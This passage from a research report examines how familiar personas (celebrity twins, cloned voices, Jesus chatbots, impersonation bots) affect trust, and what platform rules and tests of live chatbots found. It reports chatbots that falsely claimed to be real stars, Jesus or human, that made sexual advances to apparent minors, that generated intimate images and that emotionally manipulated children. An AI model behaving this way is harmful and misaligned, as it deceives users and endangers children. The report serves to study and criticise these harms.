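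These findings do not directly contradict the celebrity experiments, because a smaller distance between ratings of the creator and the character is different from higher trust in the character. Suppose a follower rates a creator's trustworthiness 3 out of 7, and rates the character 3 when it has a stranger's voice and 5 when it has the creator's. Her trust in the character has risen by two points, but the distance has grown from 0 to 2, which would count as evidence against transfer. Most followers presumably trust the creators they follow, so higher trust in the character would usually reduce the distance. The result is therefore some evidence that the voice did little for trust, but weaker evidence than a direct comparison of trust ratings would give.

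The way the character was presented also limited the voice's effect. It had a cloned familiar voice but a stranger's face, whereas Jackman's twin had both his voice and his face. Participants complained of stiff facial movement, artificial speech and a mismatch between voice and appearance. They often recognised the creator's voice, and some said it slightly softened their bad impression of the character. They heard only short, neutral statements and could not ask the character anything. A fluent, well-animated double might have more effect, but adding a well-known voice to a clumsy avatar will probably achieve little.

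### Voices that listeners do not recognise

Recognizing a celebrity's voice can reduce its influence. Advertisers have long hired famous actors to narrate commercials without showing or naming them. In *Implicit Assimilation and Explicit Contrast*, Forehand and Perkins (2005) asked 232 students how much they liked various celebrities and brands. About a month later, the students watched real advertisements that had never aired where they lived. David Duchovny spoke for Sprint, Donald Sutherland for Volvo, David Hyde Pierce for Lipton and Willem Dafoe for Qwest.

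The students identified the actor correctly in only 29% of cases. When they failed to identify him, the change in their opinion of the brand was 0.19 points more favourable for each extra point of liking for the actor. When they did identify him, the change was 0.20 points less favourable for each extra point. Students who recognised an actor they disliked liked the brand more than before, by an average of 0.44 points, but there were only 18 such cases.

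Forehand and Perkins explain this with the set/reset model, in which people who notice that something irrelevant is affecting their judgement try to subtract its influence, and sometimes subtract too much. A student who recognises Donald Sutherland's voice can discount it, since Sutherland presumably knows no more about Volvos than anyone else, while a student who hears only a pleasant, unidentified voice has no known influence to subtract.

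The researchers also timed how quickly students sorted brand names together with pleasant or unpleasant words, a test in which it is hard to adjust answers deliberately. Students who had more positive associations with an actor also had more positive associations with the brand, whether or not they had recognised him. So the correction seems to have changed what students said about the brand but not their underlying association with it. Someone who has consciously discounted a celebrity might still favour the product when choosing in a hurry.

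The effects were small. The whole statistical model explained only about 3% of the variation in how the students' stated opinions changed. The researchers also did not assign students to recognise a voice, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they listened. But in *A Tiger and a President*, Tanner and Maeng (2012) found something similar with faces. They digitally blended unfamiliar faces with those of the golfer Tiger Woods and President George Bush. Nobody consciously recognised either man, yet the blending influenced how trustworthy the faces seemed.

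These experiments help explain why a recognised voice did so little for Kuch and colleagues' avatar, but not why Jackman gained so much from being recognised. Perhaps listeners correct for a celebrity's influence only when they think he is irrelevant. Forehand and Perkins expected less correction for open endorsements, because these give the audience some information about the product. A digital twin merges the endorser with the product, so a user may see no outside influence to discount.

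For voice assistants, the worry may then be a voice that sounds faintly like someone famous. In *Are Familiar Voices More Trustworthy?*, Nawshin, Freel and colleagues planned to test such blends, for example a voice that is 25% like a celebrity and 75% like Alexa or Siri. The project's aim, according to a later account, *Are Familiar Voices More Believable?*, is to find out whether familiarity makes people more likely to believe misinformation. The team had surveyed 110 people to find six celebrities whose voices young adults know, and then tested clones of those voices on another 102. These were preparations for the experiment, so they don't yet show that a celebrity-like voice makes a falsehood more believable.

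CREST's *Synthetic Celebs, Fabricated Family* reports preliminary signs that familiarity with a celebrity makes clones of their voice harder to spot.

### A copy of the listener's own voice

In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray tested whether people would trust software that spoke in a copy of their own voice, which may be the voice most familiar to them. They measured trust by a decision about money, which is harder to make casually than a rating on a questionnaire.

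The 1,118 participants telephoned a number and read a consent statement aloud, from which a computer could clone their voices. Each then played one round of a game with an automated partner. The law professor Eyal Zamir described the stakes in a later version in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews. The player could keep $1.25 or hand it to the partner. The partner could then take $3.50 and leave the player with nothing, or roll a die. A 1 gave the player nothing, and any other number gave the player $3.50. The partner got $2.50 whatever the roll.

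If the partner rolls, the player receives about $2.92 on average (5/6 × $3.50). A player who cares only about the average return should therefore hand over the $1.25 if the partner is more than about 43% likely to roll (1.25 ÷ 2.92). Before deciding, some players received a message from the partner, usually a promise to roll. It came as text, in a standard male voice or in a clone of the player's own voice. The researchers also told some players that the partner was an AI.

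Overall, 75% of players trusted the partner. Trust was highest, at 89.5%, among those who heard their own voice and knew they were dealing with an AI. This was significantly higher than among those who heard the standard voice, whether or not the researchers had disclosed the AI, but the difference became marginal after correcting for the number of comparisons. However, a cloned voice did no better than a written message. The cloned speech came from telephone recordings and sounded rough, so it may have done better than the standard voice partly because it was a less off-putting way to deliver a promise.

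The standard voice was also male for everyone, though nearly half the players were women, so some of the benefit of cloning could have come from hearing a voice of one's own sex. In a follow-up with 666 people, the researchers added a third option, a voice drawn at random from a collection of speakers. Players were more likely to trust voices closer to their own in pitch and other acoustic features. *Digital Lyrebirds*, the later journal article on this research, confirms the effect of cloning and attributes it partly to a sense of similarity. The effect was also stronger when the audio was clearer, so today's better clones might influence people more.

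Telling players that the partner was an AI made no detectable difference to trust, either overall or in combination with a clone. But the groups who heard clones had only about 110 people each, so a difference of several percentage points could have gone undetected. Many players may also have guessed from the rough audio that they were dealing with a machine, and so learned little from the notice. Schanke and colleagues cite a field experiment at a Chinese lender where disclosing that a telephone salesperson was an AI cut loan renewals by 79.7%. The people taking those calls may have had less reason to suspect that the caller was an AI.

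Another limit, Zamir points out, is that the notice told players their partner was a bot but not that it was imitating them. Someone who learns that a company has copied their voice to win them over has a new reason for suspicion, and the experiment didn't test how people react to this. Labelling a celebrity persona only as an AI also leaves the imitation undisclosed.

A player's own voice is also an unusual kind of familiar persona, because the player may not recognise it and knows of no reputation attached to it. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* says that similarity to the listener matters most when there is no other way to judge the speaker. Listeners can often identify a celebrity immediately and draw on what they already think of that person. The investment game is therefore better evidence that a voice can affect trust without being recognised than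 that a film star's voice would affect trust.

The partner in the 2022 game always rolled the die, so players who trusted it made more money on average than those who refused. The clone therefore persuaded people to make a good decision. A partner that broke its promises half the time would have shown whether the clone also made people easier to cheat.

### Outcomes the experiments measured

Experimenters usually measured adults' trust, liking or willingness to use a service, rather than whether they accepted false answers. When an agent made mistakes, the experimenters recorded how people reacted to it afterwards.

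| Experiment | What was familiar | Outcome | Result | Acceptance of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan and colleagues | Celebrity's likeness | Trustworthiness, engagement, reactions to errors | Higher trust, milder reactions | Not reported |
| *Celebrity at Your Service* | Hugh Jackman's face and voice | Trustworthiness, intention to use, forgiveness | All higher | Not reported |
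| University of Warwick | Hugh Jackman's face and voice | Trust in health message, intention to act | Higher trust, linked to intention | Not reported |
| Qi and colleagues | Celebrity or expert | Trust, purchase decisions | Benefit depended on intelligence | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Professor's face and voice | Perceived knowledge, trust, liking | All higher | Not reported |
| van Veggel and colleagues | Well-known avatar | Evaluation of tool, political responses | No benefit | Not reported |
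| Gao and colleagues | Sheldon Cooper, in every version | Trust, realism, familiarity | Visual style affected trust, voice did not | Not reported |
| Kuch and colleagues | Lecturer's or creator's voice | Match with ratings of real person | No reliable transfer, none for trust | No |
| Forehand and Perkins | Actor's voice | Opinion of brand | Liking carried over if actor unrecognised | No |
| Schanke and colleagues | Listener's own voice | Decision to risk money | More trust than with standard voice | No, partner never cheated |
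| Nawshin and colleagues | Celebrity-like voice | Belief in misinformation | Preparatory work only | Planned |

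## Studies of chatbots that speak as religious figures

A customer who talks to Hugh Jackman's digital twin at a help desk presumably doesn't think the real Jackman is answering. But many Christians already talk to Jesus every day in prayer, so when they use a chatbot that speaks as him, they are already used to confiding in Jesus, asking him for guidance and assuming that he is right.

Text With Jesus, an app from Catloaf Software, lets people ask questions of Jesus, Mary, Joseph and nearly all of the twelve apostles. Urbain and Jammot (2025) report in *Virtual Jesus?* that it has thousands of paying subscribers. On the streaming site Twitch, a video figure resembling Jesus answers viewers' typed questions aloud. Other products have their own names, such as Norbu AI for Buddhists and Brother Junaid on the Islamic platform Salaam World. Aeschlimann (2025), in *Millionen Menschen suchen online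 spirituelle Führung, Gebete und Trost*, describes a growing market in chatbots that draw on the Bible or the Quran and are meant to serve as an on-call priest, imam or rabbi.

When a chatbot answers questions about scripture without speaking as a religious figure, a careful user can compare its answers with the text. Checking feels less necessary when the chatbot speaks as Jesus, because it seems to be the person the text quotes. No rights holder can refuse permission for such a persona, so anyone may build one.

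Reliability is also harder to define in religion than in arithmetic. A chatbot that misquotes a verse or misstates what Catholics teach has made an ordinary error. But believers disagree about whether hell exists, and no test can settle it. On such questions, one can ask only that a chatbot represent a tradition fairly and identify it.

### Five chatbots called Jesus

Anné Verhoef, a philosopher at North-West University in South Africa, compared five chatbots in *Artificial intelligence Jesus chatbots' challenge for theology* (2025). He recorded who ran each one and how it made money, then asked each chatbot who it was and whether hell exists.

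| Chatbot | Developer | Income | Who it said it was | Is there a hell? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Jesus | SupremeChaos | Advertising | Jesus Christ, the son of God | Yes, a place of eternal torment |
| Virtual Jesus | AllStars Productions | Advertising | Jesus Christ, the Son of God | Yes, eternal separation from God |
| Jesus AI | Mike Furman | Advertising | Jesus, son of God | Yes, for those who reject God's love |
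| Text With Jesus | Catloaf Software | Advertising and subscriptions | Jesus Christ | Cautious, stressing God's love |
| Ask Jesus | WeBible, known in South Korea as Chowon | Advertising | A "humble vessel" | Cautious, calling it an age-old question |

Four of the five chatbots said outright that they were Jesus. Ask Jesus claimed less when questioned, although it had opened with "Hi, I'm Jesus". Verhoef found no church involved in any of them, though WeBible describes itself as a Christian service. A premium subscription to Text With Jesus cost 900 rand a year, or about $50.

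Verhoef argues that a chatbot funded by advertising must keep people online, so its theology will drift towards whatever is most popular. His worry about the incentive is reasonable, but he looked at each product only once and so could not observe any drift. The answers on hell don't obviously fit his prediction either, because eternal torment is not the doctrine most likely to please users.

He attributes the different answers to differences in the chatbots' data and training. The developers' instructions or chance could also explain them, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Repeating each question twenty times would help to separate these explanations. The cause hardly matters to users, who heard about torment from AI Jesus and about grace from Text With Jesus, with both chatbots speaking in the first person as Jesus.

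Text With Jesus also lets users choose a faith tradition, which influences the replies. A Catholic and a Baptist can therefore each hear Jesus take their side without learning that a menu setting decided it. The same feature would be sensible in a reference work, where the answers aren't presented as Jesus's own words.

### Asking a machine and believing a preacher

In two preregistered surveys of 695 Americans, Zheng, Law and colleagues found that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often (*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, 2026). The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The finding may seem surprising, given that the Vatican has cautioned against putting artefacts in God's place and Pope Leo XIV warned in 2026 against treating AI as an oracle.

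Much of the link seems to come from a general habit of asking for advice. The surveys covered 13 sources of advice that were neither religious nor AI, and religious people consulted those more often too. The researchers estimated that this habit accounted for about 70% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second.

The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a smaller part, a little over a fifth in each survey. That belief bears directly on unearned trust, but the evidence linking it to religion is weaker. In the second survey, the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. Participants also answered all the questions in one sitting, so the data cannot establish cause and effect. People who already use chatbots for advice may come to regard them as authorities.

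*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers began at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar, built to look like the deity of mercy, recites a fixed 25-minute sermon. They surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher. Visitors rated the robot's credibility 3.12 out of 5 and the human's 3.51. Each visitor was paid 1,000 yen (about $8), and 68% of those who had heard Mindar gave some of it to the temple, compared with 80% of those who had heard the human.

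Only 39% of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's, and the sermons also differed. The gap in donations remained after adjustment for religious beliefs and earlier giving, but an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore provided a better test. A robot and a human preached the same text there on randomly assigned days. Among 239 visitors, those who heard the robot found both the preacher and the temple less credible, and gave about a quarter less. Because the researchers randomised days rather than individual visitors, anything unusual about a few days could have affected the result.

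In the third study, 274 American Christians read the same sermon online. Those who believed an AI had written it rated the author's credibility 4.40 out of 10, compared with 7.55 among those who believed a preacher had written it. They also expected to feel less committed to their faith after hearing the AI's sermon in church.

Jackson and colleagues measured credibility by asking whether the preacher was a good religious role model and believed the message. A machine that believes nothing should score badly on that measure. A listener could rate Mindar low and still accept everything it recited about Buddhism, so the low scores are not evidence that people disbelieve a machine's statements.

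The two sets of findings also involve different comparisons. Zheng and colleagues compared more religious people with less religious ones, while Jackson and colleagues compared a machine with a human in the same role. Suppose a devout woman rates her priest's moral advice 9 out of 10 and a chatbot's 5, while her secular neighbour rates them 4 and 3. The devout woman rates the chatbot higher than her neighbour does, but much lower than her priest. She may also be willing to ask the chatbot about a subject on which she would not accept a sermon from it.

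Neither team tested a chatbot that claims to be divine. The surveys asked about chatbots in general. Mindar looks like a holy figure, but the questionnaire called it a robot priest. Mindar did not reach a human preacher's level even with a deity's likeness. The researchers did not compare it with a plain robot, so the likeness may have helped or hurt by an unknown amount.

### An AI Jesus in a confessional

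The best-documented use of a divine persona took place in Lucerne, Switzerland. From 23 August to 20 October 2024, visitors to St Peter's Chapel, a Catholic church, could enter a confessional and talk through the lattice to a moving image of Jesus. Its makers called it an artwork and describe it in *Deus in Machina* (Haslbauer, Reichherzer et al., 2025).

Software turned the visitor's speech into text and removed names and similar details. It then searched for Bible passages related to the visitor's words and passed them, with instructions to speak as Jesus, to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. An animated likeness of Philipp Haslbauer, one of the makers, spoke the reply. After a set number of turns, the figure closed with a prayer or blessing. The biblical content came mainly from the passage search, although some press accounts say the makers trained the model on the New Testament.

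Visitors held about 900 conversations, on subjects including love, loneliness, war, the afterlife and sexual abuse in the Church. Most described themselves as Christians and were between 40 and 70, according to ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine*. Marco Schmid, the theologian who led the project, said that people "didn't come to make jokes". Most came once, but a few returned several times, and Haslbauer and colleagues had the impression that these repeat visitors were often looking for connection.

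According to blue News, 60% of the 290 people who filled in a questionnaire said they had felt religiously or spiritually stimulated. The heise online article *Art experiment* reports that two thirds had a spiritual experience, which is a stronger claim. The 60% also depends on who chose to respond. If each of the 900 conversations was with a different visitor, only 174 of 900 visitors are known to have reported this feeling, and the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 87%.

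Visitors who felt stimulated did not necessarily believe what the figure said, and the questionnaire results published so far don't show how many acted on its advice. The chapel also didn't offer the same conversation without Jesus, so the setting, the novelty and the model's fluency may explain much of the reaction. Haslbauer and colleagues suggest removing the deity from a later version to see whether people still feel a spiritual connection. In a pilot with 18 people, who heard only a voice, one participant thought such an important persona was the wrong choice for regular use.

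Opinions of the answers varied. Livenet's *900 Menschen reden mit KI-Jesus in Luzerner Kirche* reports that a Swiss radio editor found them empathetic and clever but sometimes repetitive, their wisdom closer to calendar mottoes than to theology. Stol.it's *Mit dem KI-Jesus im Beichtstuhl* quotes Schmid's complaint that the figure fired off answers like a cannon, without pauses. Sceptical theologians had also told him that they might have been better pastors if they had spoken with as much balance and empathy.

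The answers could also be contentious. A reporter for the Swiss newspaper NZZ (2024) asked why the Catholic Church condemns gay and lesbian acts if God loves everyone. Speaking as Jesus, the figure replied that the Church is a human institution and can sometimes err in interpreting scripture, a view that many Catholics hold and many reject. Schmid told Swiss radio that the answers had matched the chapel's own theology in every test, but NZZ notes that the programmers could not foresee what the figure would say.

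The chapel had more safeguards than a typical app. Notices and staff told visitors that the conversation was not a confession and warned them not to reveal personal details. A theologian was often there to talk afterwards, and the chapel's offices were less than ten metres away. The favourable reactions in Lucerne are therefore weak evidence of how people respond to Text With Jesus when they use it alone.

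### Access, education and labels

Developers and sympathetic clergy defend these products mainly by arguing that they reach people who would not approach a priest. Stol.it reports the argument that AI could help people who are at first too ashamed to talk to a human. Thomas Schlag, a theologian in Zurich whom Aeschlimann interviewed, agrees that many people find it hard to contact a pastor, and chatbots might help bring some lapsed Christians back towards religious life. Some participants in the Lucerne pilot imagined the system as a first point of contact.

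Schlag objects that a chatbot has no experience of life and does not contradict its user, whereas people develop through disagreement. He also thinks that religion depends on community and shared practice, which a private chat cannot supply. Design can partly address the first objection. The Lucerne figure had instructions to challenge visitors who wanted to change, though some pilot participants still found it too mild. On the second objection, Zheng and colleagues found that religious people consulted chatbots alongside other sources of advice, which is mildly reassuring, but a single survey cannot show whether someone who starts with a chatbot later stops going to church.

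Stephane Peter, who runs Catloaf Software, told Urbain and Jammot that the purpose of Text With Jesus is to educate. When another NZZ journalist tried the app in 2023, the Jesus character's first answer was wrong. That was one answer from a much older model, and current models are more accurate about scripture. But as the quotations improve, users have less reason to suspect the interpretation that comes with them.

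The American organisation Catholic Answers also had an educational aim when it launched an AI priest called Father Justin in 2024. The character was a fictional grey-bearded man in a cassock, so users could recognise him as a priest but not as a particular person. Aeschlimann reports that the chatbot told a journalist that a baby could be baptised with the sports drink Gatorade in an emergency. It also absolved users of their sins, which only a priest can do. After a public backlash, Catholic Answers removed the character's clerical title within two days, according to Zheng and colleagues.

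The two mistakes had different causes. Catholic baptism requires water, so the Gatorade answer would have been wrong from any character. The model gave absolution because it had been told to play a priest, and giving absolution is part of that role. Removing the priest persona addresses the second mistake and may make users more likely to question the first, but it does not correct the model's errors about baptism.

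Like the Mahomes chatbot, some chatbots in Verhoef's comparison contradicted the AI labels that developers can also cite in their defense. The page for AI Jesus described a version of Christ "fully aware of his existence as an AI", but the chatbot greeted its user as Jesus Christ. Text With Jesus carried a disclaimer of any divine insight at the bottom of its web page, but the character in the chat said he was Jesus. Verhoef asked the chatbots who they were, not whether they were machines, so these replies are not quite denials of being bots. Still, at least four of the five would have given a false answer to a user who sincerely asked who was speaking.

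As with Rey, most users presumably know that the figure isn't really writing to them, but they may still respond as if they were talking to a person. Aeschlimann describes a German television documentary in which a couple who had lost a child asked an AI pastor why it had happened to them. It suggested that the purpose might have been to give them a deeper sensitivity to life and its fragility. The woman wept and said she felt she was speaking to a real person. Some bereaved parents would find that answer comforting and others would find it cruel, and a human pastor could have watched her face to see how she was taking it before continuing.

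Users also ask chatbots that speak as religious figures about worldly matters. In 2023, Christian Today's *A chatbot willing to take on questions of all kinds* reported that viewers of the AI Jesus on Twitch consistently treated it as an authority on both personal and spiritual matters. One asked why God allows war, and another asked how to stay motivated while exercising. This resembles the halo effect that may explain why people thought Jackman's double was good at customer service, though it is an observer's impression rather than a measurement. A co-founder of Bible Chat, a popular Christian app, says its users bring it psychological, financial and career problems. A chatbot can give plainly wrong answers on those subjects, however accurate it is about the Gospels.

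### Fake popes and pastors

Living clergy, unlike Jesus, can disown AI imitations of themselves, and they increasingly have to. In May 2025, a 36-minute video appeared to show Pope Leo XIV addressing Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, and the Vatican had to announce that it was fake. Leo later refused a request to authorise an AI version of himself that would have given anyone online a private audience. In November 2025, Mike Schmitz, an American priest with a large following on YouTube, warned his viewers about AI-generated videos of him. Other pastors have warned their congregations about imitations that ask for money.

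These fakes work differently from a Jesus app because they depend on the viewer not knowing that a machine is involved. The sermon experiment by Jackson and colleagues suggests roughly how much this concealment helps. Readers of the same text rated its author's credibility about three points higher out of ten when they thought a preacher had written it. They did not know that preacher, so a forger who copies their own pastor may gain more. In Singapore, visitors also gave more money after hearing a human than after hearing a robot. People who are sensibly reserved about a robot in the pulpit would have no reason to be reserved about a video that they believed showed their own priest.

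A donation appeal is also easier to fake than a long conversation. The fake has to be convincing only until the viewer pays, and the request may look normal because churches regularly ask for donations. A warning from the real pastor helps viewers who see it before donating.

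## Platform rules on impersonation and what tests of live chatbots found

A priest can warn his followers about a fake of himself, but he usually needs the platform to remove it. The large AI companies all restrict impersonation in some way, but their rules differ on whom users may imitate and whether a label makes an imitation acceptable. People who tested live chatbots found many that seemed to break the companies' own rules.

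### Whom users may imitate

Meta's written rules on impersonation are among the strictest. Its AI Studio lets people create chatbots and share them on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. According to ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler, Jesus*, a summary of an NBC News investigation, Meta bans chatbots of living people who have not consented, anyone who died in the past 100 years, trademarked fictional characters, and religious figures such as Jesus and Muhammad. Under these rules, a user could make a chatbot of Napoleon but not of Elvis Presley or Mickey Mouse, and Catloaf Software could not publish its Jesus chatbot there.

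Character.AI's guidelines prohibit users from using anyone's name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". *Impersonation Prohibition*, by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, notes that the guidelines never define a permissible context. Read literally, the rule requires both permission and a permissible context, which would rule out most of the site's celebrity characters. The terms of service are more lenient. Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review, identifies an exception for parody and commentary.

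OpenAI lets users build and share custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. ConductAtlas quotes the company as forbidding users to impersonate real people "in misleading ways", or to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. The impersonation rule leaves room for a GPT that openly imitates a real person without their approval.

Smaller companies have made other choices. JanitorAI, a role-play site, permits widely recognised celebrities but bans private individuals, influencers and streamers. The ban protects people who may have no lawyer or publicist, but it does not cover the people users are most likely to know. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* requires a real person's express consent, allows labelled parody, and bans any chatbot that appears to be a minor.

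App stores and voice-cloning companies also set conditions. In 2025, Apple required apps with user-made content to filter it and to let people report it and block abusive users. It also told developers to get permission before using other people's trademarks or copyrighted material, but left developers to police individual characters. ElevenLabs, which sells voice clones, forbade customers to clone a voice without consent or a legal right, though for its quickest service it relied on customers to tick a box confirming that they had one or the other.

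Rules on labels and minors vary just as much. Creators who make AI versions of themselves on Meta's services cannot switch off the AI label, according to Make Influence, a marketing company. Koh (2026) reports in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* that OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 19 August 2026 and automatically gives a teen account to any registered user its software judges to be under 18.

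| Company | Real people | Fictional characters | Parody and AI labels | Who may complain | Minors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Only with consent; nobody who died within 100 years | No trademarked characters | Spokesman accepted labelled parody in 2025; creators' AI versions always carry a label | Person depicted, whose report is evidence of lack of consent | Parental controls and limits on mature content |
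| Character.AI | Only with permission, apart from parody and commentary | Company removes characters after copyright complaints | Parody exempt; page carries an AI notice | Users and copyright owners | No open-ended chat under 18 |
| OpenAI | No misleading impersonation | Trademark owners can object | No claiming to be human when sincerely asked | Any user, with a separate route for trademark owners | Teen version of ChatGPT |
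| Google | AI images and videos only with the person's consent | YouTube fan channels must identify themselves | An AI label does not excuse impersonation | Adults depicted, after a selfie check | Under-18s cannot use the likeness form |

YouTube, which Google owns, comes closest to directly addressing whether a label excuses impersonation. In its *Impersonation policy*, YouTube tells creators to disclose AI content but warns that disclosure is "not a free pass" to impersonate someone. A fan channel must also identify itself as one in its name or handle.

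Google accepts complaints about AI likenesses made with its tools only from the person depicted, who must be at least 18, sign in with a personal account and pass a selfie check. The complaint must include an image or video, and the form does not accept audio. These rules exclude actors under 18, the families of dead singers, and actors who have only a recording of their cloned voice to submit. If a complaint succeeds, the offending user may lose their account, but Google handles requests to remove the content separately.

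Relying on complaints from the person portrayed works poorly for chatbots, because a singer can search for chatbots with her name but cannot read what they tell people in private. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a related problem in a case about intimate AI imagery. Meta had said it had no sign that the woman in a video was real, since she had not reported it. The Board said Meta should treat AI impersonation as non-consensual by default. If Meta applied the same principle to chatbots, the maker would have to show permission, and the person portrayed would not have to find the chatbot first.

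### Unauthorised celebrities on Meta's services

NBC News found two dozen user-made chatbots that broke Meta's rules, although Meta said it reviewed them before release. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used celebrities' names and faces without their consent, including those of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. In several weeks of test conversations, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real stars, routinely made sexual advances and often suggested meeting in person. When a tester asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of them in lingerie or in the bath.

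Users had also made public chatbots of child actors. One portrayed Walker Scobell, a film star who was then 16. When asked for a picture of him at the beach, the chatbot generated a lifelike shirtless image and added, "Pretty cute, huh?"

Ordinary users had made many of the celebrity chatbots, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two of Taylor Swift and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. The Swift chatbots invited a Reuters tester to the singer's home in Nashville and to her tour bus. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the employee had created her chatbots to test the product. According to data displayed on the employee's chatbots, people had interacted with them more than 10 million times.

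That figure shows that the chatbots reached people far beyond a test team, but it doesn't show how many people talked to the Swift chatbot or believed it. It includes the employee's other chatbots, such as a dominatrix and a simulator of the Roman Empire, and one user can account for hundreds of interactions.

Stone told Reuters that Meta's tools should not have produced intimate images of adult celebrities or any pictures of child celebrities. He blamed the lingerie pictures on failures to enforce Meta's policies. Meta prohibits "direct impersonation", but Stone considered celebrity chatbots acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found that many carried the label and some did not. Shortly before publication, Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots, both labelled and unlabelled, and Stone declined to explain why.

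His defence sets a looser standard than the ban on living people who have not consented. It also relies on a broad meaning of "parody". Readers usually recognise a parody by how it treats its subject, such as exaggerating a singer's habits until they are funny. A chatbot that flirts in earnest and gives Swift's home as a meeting place does little of this, and the Mahomes chatbot on Character.AI contradicted its own label by insisting it was the real Mahomes.

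An imitation can also endanger the person portrayed. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that users might form romantic attachments to a chatbot that resembles and claims to be a star, and that stalkers already endanger his members. A parody label would protect the star only if the most obsessive users took notice of it.

Reuters had already reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Stone said that the passage was an error and that Meta was revising the document. By October, Meta had tightened its moderation rules for AI Studio and added parental controls and limits modelled on the PG-13 film rating, according to *Meta Adds Teen-Safety Controls Following "Flirty" AI Chatbot Scandal* (botbeat, 2025).

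### Fifty hours on Character.AI

A few days after the Reuters investigation, ParentsTogether Action and its partner Heat Initiative published a more systematic test of Character.AI. Adult researchers opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15, including Emma, the Star Wars fan who talked to Rey. For each child, they chose ten chatbots that had at least 5,000 previous interactions and would appeal to someone of that age, sex and interests.

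The researchers talked with each of the 50 chatbots for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. They also registered the accounts at that age, except for 12-year-old Olivia's, which they registered as 13 because the site did not accept anyone younger. They then dropped chatbots that gave only perfunctory replies and kept 26 that offered ideas and showed curiosity. Longer conversations with these brought the total to about 50 hours, adding nearly an hour and a half for each.

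The researchers logged 669 harmful interactions, or one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful interactions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

The researchers counted each reply with harmful content as one harm, however long it was. One bad conversation could therefore add dozens of harms to the total, and very different replies counted equally. A chatbot's claim that it felt abandoned while the child was away counted the same as Rey's reply helping Emma to hide her pills. The rate also partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers spent most of their time with the liveliest chatbots and raised sensitive subjects themselves in some conversations.

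These choices would make the test a poor estimate of what an ordinary child would encounter in a week, but they do much less to excuse the chatbots' replies. The Mahomes chatbot offered a marijuana edible to a user who had said he was 15. A chatbot of Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, persuaded a 13-year-old that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her. A system with two separate indications that it is talking to a child should not give such answers, even when the child asks awkward questions.

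Character.AI told reporters that it could not comment on the design of the tests because the two groups had not consulted it. It added that users made the characters for entertainment, much of it fan fiction, and that every chat carried a notice to treat what a character says as fiction. This defense answers complaints about false statements better than complaints about grooming, because a fictional setting does not make a sexual approach to a real 12-year-old any safer.

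Some of the worst examples came from stock characters rather than famous ones. A 34-year-old teacher had romantic feelings for a 12-year-old pupil, and a dermatologist gave a 13-year-old medical advice and then claimed to be a real human. If invented adults and celebrities on the same site behave equally badly, the most likely cause is the model and its filters, and a ban on celebrity chatbots would leave much of the problem in place. A familiar name may still have drawn the child in, since the testers chose chatbots by searching for things each child liked, as a real child might.

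Character.AI already had safeguards at the time, having announced new safety features for teenagers in December 2024 and a weekly report for parents in March 2025. The researchers found that the report was not part of setting up an account, so teenagers had to find it themselves to be supervised. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* found that its testers could easily get round both age gates and Character.AI's protections for teenagers.

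### Two million greetings

We can learn little about the millions of other chatbots from a test of 50 chosen for their appeal to particular children. Lee and Joseph (2025) studied the site as a whole in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. Between July 2024 and January 2025, their software visited more than 3 million character pages. It started with users whose characters were on the home page, moved on to the people those users followed, and took up to five characters from each person. The analysis covers 2.1 million greetings in English, which are the opening messages that set the scene for both the user and the model.

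Lee and Joseph estimated how many characters were familiar personas by searching the characters' names and greetings for people and works that belong to a fandom, such as Harry Potter or a particular Japanese cartoon. Their widest measure linked 54% of the characters to a fandom. A stricter measure linked 25.5%, and human readers who checked it found almost no mislabelled characters.

Most of the 22.3 billion chats with fandom-related characters were with fictional ones. Cartoons and other animated series accounted for 39% of the total, and video games for 17%. Real people, mainly Korean pop singers, YouTube personalities and athletes, accounted for 2.2 billion chats, or about a tenth. The site's guidelines now forbid impersonating real people without permission, but the crawl predates the current wording and some of the chatbots may have been parody.

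People on the site generally write stories together. Lee and Joseph describe chatbot creation there as open and encouraged, often "with the aim of play rather than ill intent". One of the most popular characters, the villain Sukuna, opens by ordering the user to bow down, and users are unlikely to go to him for sound advice. Much of the use of familiar personas therefore involves little of the trust that would make a wrong answer dangerous, and a rule that removed them all would also end many harmless games.

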